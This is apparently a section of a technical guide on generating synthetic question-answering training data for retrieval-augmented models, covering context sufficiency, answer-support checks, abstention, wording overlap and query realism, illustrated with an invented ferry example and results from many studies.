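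An explicit instruction to use only the source material greatly reduces unsupported answers. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, wrote three-part questions, supplied reference material for only some of the parts, and tested how two models handled the others. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the uncovered parts and Llama 3.1 8B on 90%. Adding one sentence that told the model to use only the material, and to say so when it didn't cover a part, cut these rates to 0% and 6%. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports that a model with a similar instruction abstained on all 147 questions when the passages were off topic, although it had answered 83.7% of them correctly with no passages. A generator prompt should include such an instruction, but this doesn't guarantee that every answer will be supported.

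Fictional documents expose the remaining leaks, because a generator can't have memorised facts about invented events. If it gives a detail that the document doesn't contain, such as the price of a fictional ferry conversion, it made that detail up. Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025) applied this idea on a larger scale in *NeoQA*. They had GPT-4o invent 15 sequences of news events, with their own people and organisations, then write news articles and questions about them. These questions can test whether a model uses the articles, but they don't eliminate guessing. Without any articles, GPT-4 Turbo chose the correct answer from four options for 53.6% of the questions that linked two facts, about twice the rate expected by chance. Glockner and colleagues found no obvious giveaway, but they suspect that text generated by one language model is somewhat predictable to another.

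For real documents, the usual tool is a closed-book check, which gives a model the question without the passage. *HeurekaBench* (2026), a test for AI research assistants, dropped multiple-choice questions that both GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 answered correctly this way. This makes sense for a test, but it would discard many good training records, because an answer that a model could have recalled may still be in the passage. For training data, it is more useful to flag these records and look more closely at whether the passage supports their answers.

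### Multi-hop and ambiguous cases

Some questions can be answered only by combining several facts, or "hops". Joren and colleagues count a context as sufficient for such a question if it contains all of them. For example, a context that says only that Bob's mother was born in New York isn't sufficient to answer where Bob was born. It becomes sufficient if it adds that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

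The link between two facts is easy to overlook. If passage [1] is removed and [2] keeps its Halvik title, the remaining text is not enough to answer "What powers the ferry that entered service in 1987?" Passage [2] contains the right answer, "batteries", but no passage identifies the Halvik ferry as the one from 1987. Glockner and colleagues found this kind of gap the hardest for the models they tested. In 70% to 91% of the errors on such questions, depending on the model, the model answered as if nothing were missing.

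*RARE* (2026), which describes a method for testing search systems, notes that generated questions meant to need two facts often needed only one, or relied on additional facts that the source text didn't contain.

Sufficiency is harder to define for ambiguous questions. Joren and colleagues give the example of the question "What sport does Mia play?" with a context that describes a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball. They call this context sufficient because it separates the two readings and answers both. By the same rule, passages [1] and [3] together are sufficient for "How many passengers does the ferry carry?", and the target should be "140 on the Halvik ferry and 210 on the Torsund ferry", not one number. Other researchers would have the student abstain here. Either rule can work, but mixing them gives the student conflicting targets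 for the same kind of question.

The passage itself may be ambiguous. Joren and colleagues consider "Ali lives in Paris" insufficient for answering which country Ali lives in, since there is also a Paris in Texas. The context becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. Many readers would have accepted "France" without the detail about the train. The definition of support allows for this disagreement by referring to a "chosen level of confidence", and a developer has to choose a level for sufficiency too. Passage [2] in the ferry data is a more plausible case, because without its title it could be about either ferry.

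A context can also support two good answers when the answer key has only one. *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* describes a HotpotQA question about the profession that Boris Barnet and Baltasar Kormákur share. The key gives "film director", but the passages support "actor" equally well.

### Six kinds of insufficiency

In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) distinguish six reasons why a model should not give a definite answer. They built a test by altering answerable questions and passages to introduce each one. The ferry passages can illustrate all six.

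| Kind | Question | Why the passages don't settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | How much did the battery conversion cost? | None of them gives a price. |
| Ambiguity | How many passengers does the ferry carry? | They describe two ferries. |
| Contradiction | How many passengers does the Halvik ferry carry? | Passage [1] gives 140, and an added passage gives 160. |
| False premise | When did the Torsund ferry switch to batteries? | According to [3], it runs on diesel. |
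| Wrong level of detail | Which type of battery does the Halvik ferry use? | Passage [2] mentions only "batteries". |
| Opinion or prediction | Which ferry is nicer to travel on? | Capacity and crossing time don't settle a matter of taste. |

The categories overlap. The battery type is also a missing fact, and a question about next year's ticket price would be both a prediction and a missing fact. The categories are still useful, because a dataset with only missing facts would leave the student unprepared for the other five. They may also need different responses. "I don't know" is a poor reply to the question with the false premise, since the student can use the passages to correct that premise.

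Models find these distinctions difficult. In the *RefusalBench* test, a model had to abstain and give the right reason. The best result was 73.0% with a single document (Claude Sonnet 4) and 47.4% with several (DeepSeek-R1). Models tended to choose "missing information" whatever the defect was, and almost none recognised when the level of detail was wrong. These scores understate how often the models abstained, because abstaining for the wrong reason counted as an error. The reason hardly matters for a student model that abstains only by saying "I don't know".

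However, passages with the wrong level of detail do cause wrong answers. In *CLADE*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) asked models which disease a given drug treats, with five diseases and "not enough information" as the options. For lovastatin, the right answer is familial hyperlipidemia, but a passage might mention only hyperlipidemia, the broader family. Qwen2.5 7B abstained on 83.8% of questions when the passages named neither the disease nor its family, and on 55.3% when they named only the family.

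Some of these questions are harder than others regardless of the passage, so Rayeed and colleagues also compared each model's answers with and without it. After this adjustment, a family name reduced abstention by an average of 13.8 points across three models, and about half of the additional answers were wrong. Instructing the models to abstain when the passage named only a broad category didn't solve the problem. Training data should therefore include records of this kind, although a generator asked for "unanswerable questions" will probably write mostly questions about facts missing from the passage.

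The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a way to tell ambiguous questions from contradictory ones. The model's developers had a judge compare the reference answer with a common alternative. If both answers met the conditions in the question, the question was ambiguous, and if neither did, it was contradictory. The developers dropped both types, but someone who needs unanswerable examples could keep and label them.

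### Entailment models

Generated answers lack support often enough to need automatic checks. *Structural Entropy Guided Agent for Detecting and Repairing Knowledge Deficiencies in LLMs* (2025) reports a hand check of 501 generated question-answer pairs, in which 98 answers, about 20%, had no support in the facts given to the generator.

An entailment model takes a source text and a statement and estimates whether the statement follows from the text, contradicts it, or does neither. For the ferry record, the developer would combine the question and the target into "The Halvik ferry carries 140 passengers" and test that against [1]. These models are small enough to run on millions of records.

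Joren and colleagues tested an entailment model with 11 billion parameters on 115 human-labelled items. When the model labelled a context as entailing the known answer, the context was sufficient 93.8% of the time, but it labelled only 72.6% of the sufficient contexts this way. Its overall accuracy was 82.6%. Searching the context for the text of the answer, which needs no model, reached 80.9%.

Neither method can be applied to the battery-cost question, because there is no answer to test. Long contexts are also a problem. Joren and colleagues had to test them in pieces and use the highest score, so a statement that needs facts from two pieces may fail even though the whole context supports it.

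Scores that measure support can also penalise a correct abstention. RAGAS, a widely used tool, measures the share of claims in a response that the context supports. Mohammadi found that it counted "I don't have that information" as an unsupported claim. It gave all 20 hand-labelled responses less than a perfect score, including five with nothing wrong in them. Developers should therefore check whether the passage supports a definite answer and, when the model abstains, whether the passage contains enough information to answer the question.

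### Round-trip consistency

The three-model method of Alberti and colleagues from 2019 is the standard example of a round-trip check. With $C$ for the passage, $Q$ for the question, and $A$ and $A'$ for the two answers, its steps are:

$$C \to A, \qquad (C, A) \to Q, \qquad (C, Q) \to A'$$

The pair is kept if $A = A'$. If the question model had received "140" and written "How many passengers does the Torsund ferry carry?", the answering model would not return 140, and the pair would be discarded. The check can therefore catch questions that don't match their answers, and often questions that the passage doesn't answer.

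Filtering also removes many good pairs. From 8 million pieces of text, one set of models produced 2.4 million pairs that passed and another produced 3.2 million. If the rates from the hand check described earlier (39% of kept pairs correct, 16% of discarded ones) apply to all the pairs, the filter discarded between 38% and 49% of the correct ones. This is a rough estimate, because the check covered only 90 pairs. Models trained on the filtered pairs still did better than those trained on the same number of unfiltered ones.

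Agreement between the two answers doesn't prove that the passage supports them. If the generator recalls Bong Joon-ho's birth year when it writes the target, it will probably recall it again when it answers the question, and the pair will pass even if the passage doesn't give the year. The GPT-4 version in *Can LLMs Augment Low-Resource Reading Comprehension Datasets?* has this weakness because the same model writes the target and answers the question. *Improved Synthetic Training for Reading Comprehension* (2020) recommends using a different and preferably stronger model for the second answer. This helps catch mistakes peculiar to one model, but two models trained on Wikipedia are likely to know the same birth year. Repeating the check without the passage would show which questions the model can answer from memory, and so which records are at risk.

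Restricting the evidence makes the check stricter. When GPT-4o wrote questions for *NeoQA*, it had access to all earlier events but was supposed to base each question on a few selected sentences. Glockner and colleagues then asked it to answer each question from those sentences alone, and removed the 1,122 questions (42.5%) on which it failed.

Comparing answers by exact match can also reject good questions, because it treats "140" and "140 passengers" as different answers. To avoid discarding too many questions, *S3-R1* (Goel, Udathu and colleagues, 2026) uses the F1 score over words instead. The generator answers each question once from the gold documents and once from 40 documents found by BM25, a keyword search, and the question is kept if the two answers overlap enough. This also tests whether a keyword search can find the evidence, which matters because the questions are used to train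 a model to search.

Word overlap is a poor measure of whether two short factual answers agree. "140" and "140 passengers" have an F1 of only 0.67, while "140 passengers per crossing" and "210 passengers per crossing" reach 0.75 because they share three of their four words, even though the numbers differ. Instructing the generator to give only the number avoids most of this problem.

### Model judges

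A judge can assess whether a passage is enough to answer a question without being given an answer. Joren and colleagues prompted the judge to list the smaller questions it would need to settle, including any about hidden assumptions or arithmetic, answer each, and then decide. Gemini 1.5 Pro was right on 93% of the 115 items with one worked example in the prompt, and on 87% without it.

They also used a cheaper judge, FLAMe, which scored 87.8%. It reads long contexts in pieces of 1,600 tokens and counts the whole as sufficient if any single piece is. If the year the Halvik ferry entered service and the year it switched to batteries fell into different pieces, FLAMe would miss that the context gives the number of years between them. (The paper's appendix prints the FLAMe prompt with the definitions of "sufficient" and "insufficient" swapped, so anyone copying it should correct them.)

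A judge has background knowledge too, and may call a passage sufficient because it can already answer the question. To prevent this, *S2G-RAG* (2026) prompts the judge to return "false" if the context doesn't clearly support an answer, even if the judge could answer correctly without the context. The judge must also list the missing facts, which makes a wrong verdict easier to spot.

The 93% score is too high to expect on harder data. Chen and colleagues ran the same prompt on a much newer model, GPT-6 Luna, using pairs of one sufficient and one insufficient record from six datasets. A judge gets a full point for ranking the sufficient record higher and half a point for a tie. For a judge that only says yes or no, the score is the average of its accuracy on the sufficient records and its accuracy on the insufficient ones. GPT-6 Luna scored 0.784, where chance is 0.5, with a low of 0.676 on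 *NeoQA*. A lower score than on the original 115 items is not surprising, because many of the insufficient records had only one needed passage removed or replaced.

Their own method, RINSE, scored 0.837 without a large model. It combines three measures: how well the passages cover each part of the question, whether any passage contains a likely answer, and how a small language model represents the passages when it processes them together. It takes about 37 milliseconds per record, which makes it attractive for filtering large datasets. It outputs a ranking score, so the developer still has to choose a cutoff.

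Judges have trouble assessing support when an answer goes slightly beyond the passage. In Mohammadi's test, one answer gave 6.5 as the required English score, although the material gave that requirement only for most programmes. Such changes were the main remaining failure once the models were instructed to stay within the material. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged unsupported additions in 2% of its own answers to covered parts, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged them in 17% of the same answers. The pilot had only 30 cases, but the gap is large enough that a developer should not rely on one judge for this. In training data, these small exaggerations would teach the student model to drop words like "most" and "usually".

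### What models do when the context is insufficient

Joren and colleagues built their judge to study how 2024 models behaved on about 1,450 questions from three datasets. Supplying passages made the models more accurate overall but less likely to abstain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them. The rate fell from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o.

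Some of this fall is appropriate, because the passages answered many of the questions. But the models also answered when they should have abstained. On the 52 human-labelled items with insufficient context, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a wrong answer 40.4% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 36.5% and GPT-4o 15.4%. Joren and colleagues suggest that simply having context may make a model more confident.

These scores are now out of date, but smaller models still have the problem. Chen and colleagues tested 12 open models with up to 32 billion parameters on 300 sufficient and 300 insufficient records. Although the prompt told the models to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer, they answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the insufficient records. They also abstained on up to 29.7% of the sufficient ones. The answer rates on insufficient records seem to conflict with Setiawan's results, in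 which small models almost never answered without a gold passage. The results probably differ because Setiawan removed all of the gold passages, while many of Chen's records kept part of the evidence or paired a passage with a question very similar to one it answers.

In the 2024 study, the leading models also correctly answered 35–62% of the questions whose context the judge had labelled insufficient. Joren and colleagues think the models answered most of these from memory, but they also found other reasons. A guess at a yes-or-no question has an even chance of being right. Sometimes the context supplied one fact and the model remembered the other. For example, when a question asked about an actress's role in a television series, the passages named the actress but not the role. In other cases, the judge was wrong and the context was sufficient. On the human-labelled items, the same models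 were right only 10–23% of the time with insufficient context, although those questions were chosen to be difficult. Developers therefore can't infer from a correct answer that the passages were sufficient.

Joren and colleagues also tried to train Mistral 7B to abstain. They took 2,000 examples from each of two datasets and made three versions of the training data. The first kept all the original answers, the second changed the answers in a random 400 examples to "I don't know", and the third did the same for 400 examples that the judge had labelled insufficient. The table gives the percentage of test questions on which each model was correct, abstained or was wrong, always with passages in the prompt.

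| Training of Mistral 7B | MuSiQue: correct / abstained / wrong | HotpotQA: correct / abstained / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 28.8 / 11.8 / 59.4 | 46.6 / 9.2 / 44.2 |
| Original answers | 31.4 / 0 / 68.6 | 43.4 / 0 / 56.6 |
| 400 random "I don't know" targets | 23.0 / 1.2 / 75.8 | 41.6 / 0.8 / 57.6 |
| 400 "I don't know" targets for insufficient context | 23.0 / 2.2 / 74.8 | 41.2 / 2.0 / 56.8 |

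Training on "I don't know" targets raised abstention slightly compared with training on the original answers. But all the trained models abstained far less and gave more wrong answers than the model with no extra training. The paper's introduction describes fine-tuning as increasing abstention while reducing correct answers, which is true only in comparison with the model trained on the original answers.

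The design of the data may explain much of this failure. The judge labeled only 44% of the HotpotQA pool as having sufficient context, so about 1,120 of the 2,000 examples lacked it. Changing the target to "I don't know" in 400 of these left about 720 that still trained the model to give a definite answer from passages that didn't contain it, nearly twice as many as trained it to abstain. In the random version, about 175 of the "I don't know" targets would have gone to questions the passages did answer. Joren and colleagues also kept the checkpoint (a saved stage of training) with the most correct answers, which gives no credit for abstaining. A fairer test would change the target of every example with insufficient context and choose the checkpoint by a score that also counts correct abstentions.

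## Questions that depend on the passage or repeat its wording

A question can make poor training data even when the passage is sufficient to answer it and the answer is well supported. The generator writes the question while looking at the passage, whereas a real user asks because they haven't found the passage yet. This difference causes three faults.

Some questions are not self-contained. For example, a reader needs passage [1] to know what "it" refers to in "According to the text, when did it begin?" and to give the answer, 1987.

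Other questions have high wording overlap, meaning they repeat the words of the gold passage. "How many passengers does the Halvik ferry carry?" makes sense on its own, but all its important words appear in passage [1].

In the third fault, answer-side intrusion, the question contains a concept that the asker would learn only from the answer or its source. "When did the Halvik boat go electric?" shares almost no words with passage [2], which mentions diesel engines and batteries, but only someone who already knows about the conversion can ask it. A traveller who doesn't know would ask what the boat runs on. A journalist covering the shipyard might well know, so whether the question is faulty depends on who is supposed to be asking.

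| Fault | Question | Better question | Uses it harms most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not self-contained | According to the text, when did it begin? | When did the Halvik ferry begin service? | Closed-book and search training |
| High wording overlap | How many passengers does the Halvik ferry carry? | How many people fit on the boat to Halvik? | Search and open-book training |
| Answer-side intrusion | When did the Halvik boat go electric? | What does the Halvik boat run on? | Search training |

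In closed-book training, the student has no document, so "according to the text" refers to nothing and may teach the student to answer as if it had one. Overlap does no harm there, but intrusion does some, because the question gives away part of what the student should recall. If a question mentions batteries and asks for the year, the student practises producing "2019" but never "batteries". In search training, both overlap and intrusion give the model clues that real queries often lack.

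Generators tend to write questions that depend on the passage or repeat its wording because having the passage in the prompt makes its words more likely in the output. "It" and "the text" also have a clear meaning inside that prompt. And the simplest way to write a question with a definite answer is to remove one piece from a statement. Removing "140" from "The Halvik ferry carries 140 passengers" leaves everything else in the question, including anything the asker shouldn't know yet.

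### Calculating wording overlap

Wording overlap is the share of a question's content words that also occur in its gold passage:

$$\text{overlap}(q,p)=\frac{|W(q)\cap W(p)|}{|W(q)|}$$

Here $W$ is the set of content words, which excludes words such as "how", "many", "does" and "the". Each word is in its dictionary form, so "carries" matches "carry".

"How many passengers does the Halvik ferry carry?" and "How many people fit on the boat to Halvik?" have the same answer, 140. The content words of the first are *passenger*, *Halvik*, *ferry* and *carry*. All four occur in [1], so the overlap is 4/4, or 1.00. The content words of the second are *people*, *fit*, *boat* and *Halvik*. Only *Halvik* occurs in [1], so the overlap is 1/4, or 0.25.

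Removing "to Halvik" would reduce the second question's overlap score to zero, but the question would no longer be self-contained. A developer who only minimises overlap will therefore produce questions that depend on the passage. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar, 2022) leaves proper names out of its overlap count for reading-comprehension questions. With names excluded, the two ferry questions score 1.00 and 0, and naming the subject does not raise a question's score.

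Other papers count every word, including "the" and "how", so a cutoff from one paper may mean something quite different under another paper's formula.

### Matching words instead of meaning

Suppose most questions in an open-book dataset are like the first one. Passage [1] contains all four of that question's content words, the Torsund passage contains three, and passage [2], with its Halvik title, contains two. A student can therefore answer correctly by picking the passage that shares the most words with the question and returning the number next to them. Training doesn't discourage this rule, because it produces the right target.

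The rule fails on "How many people fit on the boat to Halvik?" Passages [1] and [2] each share one word with the question, so the rule gives no basis for choosing between 140 passengers and 22 minutes. A student that has learned to connect "carry passengers" with people who "fit on" a boat would choose 140 passengers.

Bandel and colleagues measured how much models rely on words shared between a question and its passage. They had people rewrite 365 questions so that each shared many words with its passage, whether or not the passage answered it. One passage mentions Chrysler, 1977 and vehicle categories but doesn't answer "What vehicle category did Chrysler change to in 1977?" The models had to decide whether each question was answerable. The smaller ELECTRA model correctly classified 90.8% of the answerable questions but only 53.7% of the unanswerable ones, so shared words often misled it.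 The larger version scored 89.5% and 71.4%. Training for six passes over the data instead of one barely changed the gap on this task, although it helped a lot on another.

Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2021), in *Can Question Generation Debias Question Answering Models?*, investigated whether generated questions make the problem worse. They examined four question generators of that period, all trained on SQuAD. All four wrote questions that shared more words with their passages than the questions by SQuAD's human writers, who already copied a good deal. Shinoda and colleagues suspect that researchers had tuned the generators to match SQuAD's questions word for word, which rewards copying.

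One of their examples is a passage that describes iPods first as entertainment devices and then as business devices. A human wrote the question "Aside from recreational use, in what other arena have iPods found use?", for which BERT, a question-answering model, output the wrong answer, "entertainment". A generator given the same passage and the right answer, "business", produced "The iPod has been accepted as what kind of device?" This question copies its wording from the passage and drops the contrast with recreation, so "entertainment" would be a reasonable answer too.

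Shinoda and colleagues then added generated questions to BERT's training data. They also tried a much simpler method, which took SQuAD's human-written questions and replaced each content word that occurred in the passage with a random synonym from a dictionary. They kept a new question only if its overlap fell. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers on SQuAD test questions, first for those with an overlap of at most 0.3 and then for the rest. (Their formula includes words such as "the".)

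| Training data | BERT-base: low / high overlap | BERT-large: low / high overlap |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 70.88 / 73.22 | 77.93 / 79.33 |
| SQuAD and HarvestingQG | 69.28 / 73.15 | 76.99 / 77.58 |
| SQuAD and SemanticQG | 71.68 / 74.39 | 76.99 / 77.82 |
| SQuAD and InfoHCVAE | 73.47 / 73.50 | 76.00 / 78.02 |
| SQuAD and VQAG | 71.60 / 73.79 | 77.33 / 78.98 |
| SQuAD and synonym replacement | 73.60 / 73.08 | 78.40 / 77.94 |

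Across both test sets, questions from the four generators lowered accuracy on low-overlap questions in 9 of 16 comparisons. Shinoda and colleagues blame the generated questions' high overlap, but those questions also lowered accuracy on high-overlap questions in 10 of the 16 comparisons, including every one with BERT-large. Some of the drop therefore probably came from poor question quality rather than high overlap. The averages imply that only about 5–7% of the test questions had low overlap, so a difference of about a point on those questions could be due to chance.

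Synonym replacement is better evidence that overlap itself matters. It raised accuracy on low-overlap questions in all four comparisons, by 0.5 to 2.7 points, with only 70,000 added questions, while the generators added between 432,000 and 1.2 million. Accuracy on the other questions fell slightly in all four. The method is crude. It turned "How many documents remain classified?" into "How many text file remain classified?", and a modern generator could reword questions far better. It also needs human-written questions to start from, so a developer who has only passages can't use it.

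Overlap may also matter less for current models. *What the Query Remembers* (2026) compares ten systems for searching classical Arabic poetry. Word overlap predicted success better than similarity of meaning for only one of them, the keyword method BM25. *Conventional Contrastive Learning Often Falls Short* (2025) compares human queries with queries written by Llama 3.1 8B as search training data, using much the same 56,000 passages for both. Neither kind was clearly better, as generated queries did better on some measures and human queries on another. Adding the remaining generated queries mostly helped.

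These results are evidence against discarding every question that repeats its passage's wording. But they don't isolate the effect of overlap, since the human and generated queries differed in other ways. The tests also used ordinary web search queries. A student model that will answer customers who don't know a company's own terms needs more training questions worded differently from their passages than one that will serve the company's engineers.

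### Finding questions that need the passage

Questions that aren't self-contained are easier to fix, and the first step is a list of banned phrases. In *AQuilt*, Ke, Deng and colleagues (2025) used DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, to write training exercises from raw text. For exercises meant to be done without the text, they instructed the model to write questions that made sense alone. They then discarded questions containing phrases such as "the text" or "the context", and trained a much smaller model on the remaining data to write exercises.

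GPT-4o checked a sample of 2,000 generated questions for heavy dependence on the source text. For reading-comprehension material, it flagged 6.90% of DeepSeek-V3's questions and 0.40% of the smaller model's. For Chinese school and university subjects, the figures were 8.18% and 5.15%. It flagged no translation exercises from either model.

With the instruction alone, about one question in thirteen still depended on the text. The filter seems to have helped, though perhaps less than the 0.40% suggests, because the smaller model had also trained on human-written reading-comprehension questions. The counts also depend on how accurately GPT-4o judged the questions, and Ke and colleagues don't report checking its verdicts by hand.

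They suggest that the dependent questions explain why DeepSeek-V3's data did little for exam scores. Llama 3 8B scored 58.32 on the Chinese exams without extra training, 59.25 after training on DeepSeek-V3's exercises and 63.16 after training on the smaller model's. But Qwen2.5 7B scored slightly higher with DeepSeek-V3's exercises (88.55 against 88.44). The explanation is still a guess, because the two sets also differed in other ways, such as whether the exercises included reasoning.

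A phrase list also can't catch "How many passengers does the ferry carry?", which doesn't mention a text. *Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring* (2026) handles such cases with a judge, which is prompted to sort questions into self-contained, borderline and context-dependent. A question is context-dependent if it refers to its subject only by a pronoun or a phrase such as "the company", identifies a person only by a common surname, or assumes one particular unnamed place or work. The prompt's example is "Who is the captain of the ship?" A question that names a local council but not its country is borderline, because a reader needs outside knowledge to identify the council.

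Other projects try to prevent the fault by telling the generator to pretend it can't see the source when it writes a question. *LAKEQUEST* (Solodko, Gong and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to build a test from model descriptions, bank records and drug data. Its published prompt also includes an instruction to return nothing if the generator can't think of a good question. Code then removes questions that refer to something unnamed, such as "this table".

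This doesn't catch everything. One of the drug questions asks "Which cited reference mentions 'Lorazepam', and does that reference include an ISBN?", which makes sense only to someone looking at a particular list of references. Solodko and colleagues also had people validate every item, but those people saw the evidence next to the question, so they had little reason to notice that the question didn't identify the list.

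To keep questions from relying on the source passage, Prakash, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *QUARCH*, tell the generator that its computer architecture questions are for a job interview and that the candidates won't have read the excerpt. In a second prompt, they give a model each question without the excerpt and ask whether an expert would need more context to answer it. Experts review the questions that pass.

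That filter suits a test of general expertise, but it would work badly on the ferry data. A model whose training data lacked the figure 140 might well reply that it needs more context for "How many passengers does the Halvik ferry carry?", although the question is clear. For closed-book training, these obscure facts are often the ones the developer wants to teach. It is safer for the judge to check whether the question identifies one particular subject, as in *Knowledge Pull Requests*, than to check whether it can answer the question.

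The search-based filter from Lewis and colleagues, described earlier, is a stricter alternative. It keeps a question only if a system can find the right answer without being given the source passage. This removes unclear questions, but it may also increase the overlap in wording between questions and passages, because questions that repeat a passage's words are often easier to find answers for.

### Knowing too much to ask the question

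Answer-side intrusion is much harder to detect, because the question reads well and may not copy anything. *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation* (Ma, Wanyan and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to look for it using 100 search topics, each with a short description of someone's need. Crowdworkers who had seen only these descriptions had written 10,835 queries, about 108 per topic.

In one description, a friend is worried about mad cow disease after a trip to Britain. A person might search for "mad cow disease symptoms in humans", but a language model wrote "NHS guidance prion disease symptoms classic vs variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob". These terms are accurate, though the friend would probably learn most of them only after reading about the disease.

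Ma and colleagues had eight language models write 77,004 queries in total and split each query into concepts, meaning words or short phrases. They flagged a concept as a possible intrusion if it met all of these conditions:

- It did not appear in the description of the need.
- No crowdworker had used it for that topic.
- It was prominent in documents relevant to the topic, and occurred in at least two of them.
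- It was not a generic word.

The rules flagged 7.40% of all non-generic concepts, in 97 of the 100 topics. The rate varied with the prompt:

| What the model received | Flagged concepts |
|---|---|
| Description, with instructions to write as an expert | 5.60% |
| Description, with instructions to avoid unsupported concepts | 6.28% |
| Description only | 6.84% |
| Description and extracts from relevant documents | 8.02% |
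| Description and ten key terms from relevant documents | 10.16% |

The three main conditions included no document, so the passage can't be the only source of intrusion. A model trained on text about prion diseases can use the terms without being shown a passage. Adding extracts raised the rate only from 6.84% to 8.02%, so hiding the passage and giving the generator just a title would probably help only a little.

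The low percentage that makes the expert prompt look best is misleading, because its queries were longer and each flagged concept made up a smaller share. At least one flagged concept appeared in 41.5% of the expert prompt's queries, compared with 33.5% for the description alone. The instruction to avoid unsupported concepts, which came with an example, reduced this to 20.7%, a useful improvement for one added instruction.

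Many of the flags are wrong, however. Three people judged where a typical searcher might have learned each of 220 flagged concepts. They decided that 45.5% would have required research, or 68.2% when concepts a searcher might know from personal experience are included. The remaining flags, nearly a third, were wrong even by this looser standard. In some cases the description did contain the concept, but with the words in separate places, as with "fistula treatment". Others were common knowledge that no crowdworker happened to type. If the same shares held for all the queries, the real intrusion rate would be closer to 5% than 7.4%, or about 3% if only concepts that required research are counted.

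A language model can't easily replace the human checkers. When Ma and colleagues gave six models the same task, the models labelled as common knowledge 16% to 32% of the concepts that people thought required research. The models agreed with one another much more than with the people. Generators probably make the mistake partly because they are poor at estimating what an ordinary person doesn't know.

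Since no prompt eliminated the flags, Ma and colleagues tried selecting among the queries after generating them. For each topic, they pooled between 455 and 770 queries from the three prompts without documents and chose one with the fewest flagged concepts. In 99 of the 100 topics, the chosen query had none. The average share of flagged concepts was 0.06%, compared with 6.23% when queries were chosen at random. Five candidates per topic were enough to find a query with no flagged concepts for 95% of topics.

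The same rules selected the queries and scored them, so any intrusion the rules missed would not have lowered the 99%. The selected queries were also worse at finding relevant documents, with a ranking score of 0.157 compared with 0.176 for randomly chosen ones. Requiring the query to contain enough of the concepts that crowdworkers commonly used raised the score to 0.174.

A drop of this kind makes sense, because the flagged concepts help a search. Deleting them from queries hurt the results more than deleting the same number of other words. A search model trained on such queries therefore learns from hints that its users won't provide. Ma and colleagues studied queries for testing search systems and didn't train a model on them, so the size of the effect on a student model is unknown. Their method also needs dozens of human queries per topic, which a developer with 100,000 passages can't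 collect, but a few hundred queries on typical topics would be enough to estimate how bad the problem is.

### Generated questions and real ones

Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, compared generated questions with students' own while building a chatbot for a mathematics faculty in Warsaw. Google's Gemini Notebook wrote 1,851 questions from the faculty's web pages and documents, and 89 students contributed 322 questions that they had recently needed to ask.

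The generated questions averaged 15.7 words, and the students' questions averaged 6.8. For example, one generated question was "What administrative conditions must a student meet to register for the next semester?", while a student wrote "Session end date?"

Kucia and Gawlik then ran three search configurations on both sets and measured Hit@5, the share of questions for which the right source was among the first five results. Hit@5 was between 0.82 and 0.90 for the generated questions and between 0.53 and 0.55 for the students' questions. The students' scores cover only 165 questions, because the other 157 (49%) had no single static source. Some needed live data or personal details, and others were too vague. Gemini Notebook wrote no such questions because it started from the sources.

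The two sets of questions differed in topic as well as wording, so wording may not explain the whole drop. Class schedules made up 27.0% of the students' questions and 8.3% of the generated ones. One document, the academic calendar, was the right source for a quarter of the student questions that had a right source. The drop remained after Kucia and Gawlik adjusted for question category, and it appeared in six of the seven largest shared categories. But two questions in the same category can still be about different pages, so the adjustment doesn't rule out explanations other than wording.

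The score of 0.53 also overstates the quality of the search results for students. Always returning the five most requested pages, regardless of the question, would have scored 0.545, at least as well as any of the three systems.

One comparison does suggest that question wording affects retrieval. Adding keyword search to the same vector search raised Hit@5 from 0.849 to 0.896 on the generated questions but lowered it from 0.545 to 0.527 on the students' questions, where each search took 1.7 times as long. Kucia and Gawlik conclude that keyword search helps with long questions full of matching words and adds nothing for short ones. That is plausible, but they didn't measure wording overlap, and the drop on the students' set amounts to three questions. It is safer to conclude that keyword search helped on the generated set and made no clear difference on the students' set.

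The students' questions aren't a perfect sample of real use either, because people may write less in a survey than to a chatbot, and each student contributed several questions. Still, a training set made up only of questions like Gemini Notebook's would contain very few short ones like "Session end date?"

### Restyling questions

Developers with some real queries can use them to make generated questions more realistic. In the third stage of their FinRAG pipeline, Katerenchuk and colleagues give the generator examples of real queries and have it rewrite each question to match a chosen style, length and level of formality. For example, "What is the minimum credit score required for mortgage approval?" becomes "min credit score for mortgage".

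They compared the output with questions from a simpler pipeline that did everything in one call. The average length fell from 19.55 words to 8.85, close to the 9.91 of real queries. They also compared the mix of question types, such as "what is", "how do I" and fragments, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two mixes are identical. The divergence from real queries fell from 0.434 to 0.041. The whole pipeline changed between the two versions, so restyling may not explain all of the improvement, though it is the stage that controls length and style most directly.

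The vocabulary improved much less. A measure of shared words between generated and real queries rose only from 0.098 to 0.140, where 1 means identical vocabulary. The mortgage example shows why, since the rewrite removes words like "what" and "required" but keeps "credit", "score" and "mortgage". If the passage uses those words, the shorter question overlaps with it just as much as before. The ferry query "halvik ferry passengers" looks like something a traveller would type, but its overlap with [1] is still 1.00.

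Kirouane and Petrocheilos had the opposite problem, with generated queries that were too short. Their real Greek users wrote long questions with several parts, averaging about 176 characters, and often included the number of a specific decision or document. A generator given no examples wrote queries of about 68 characters. Shortening the questions would therefore have made them less realistic here, although it would have helped in the Warsaw study. A developer needs queries from the intended users to know whether generated questions should be longer or shorter.

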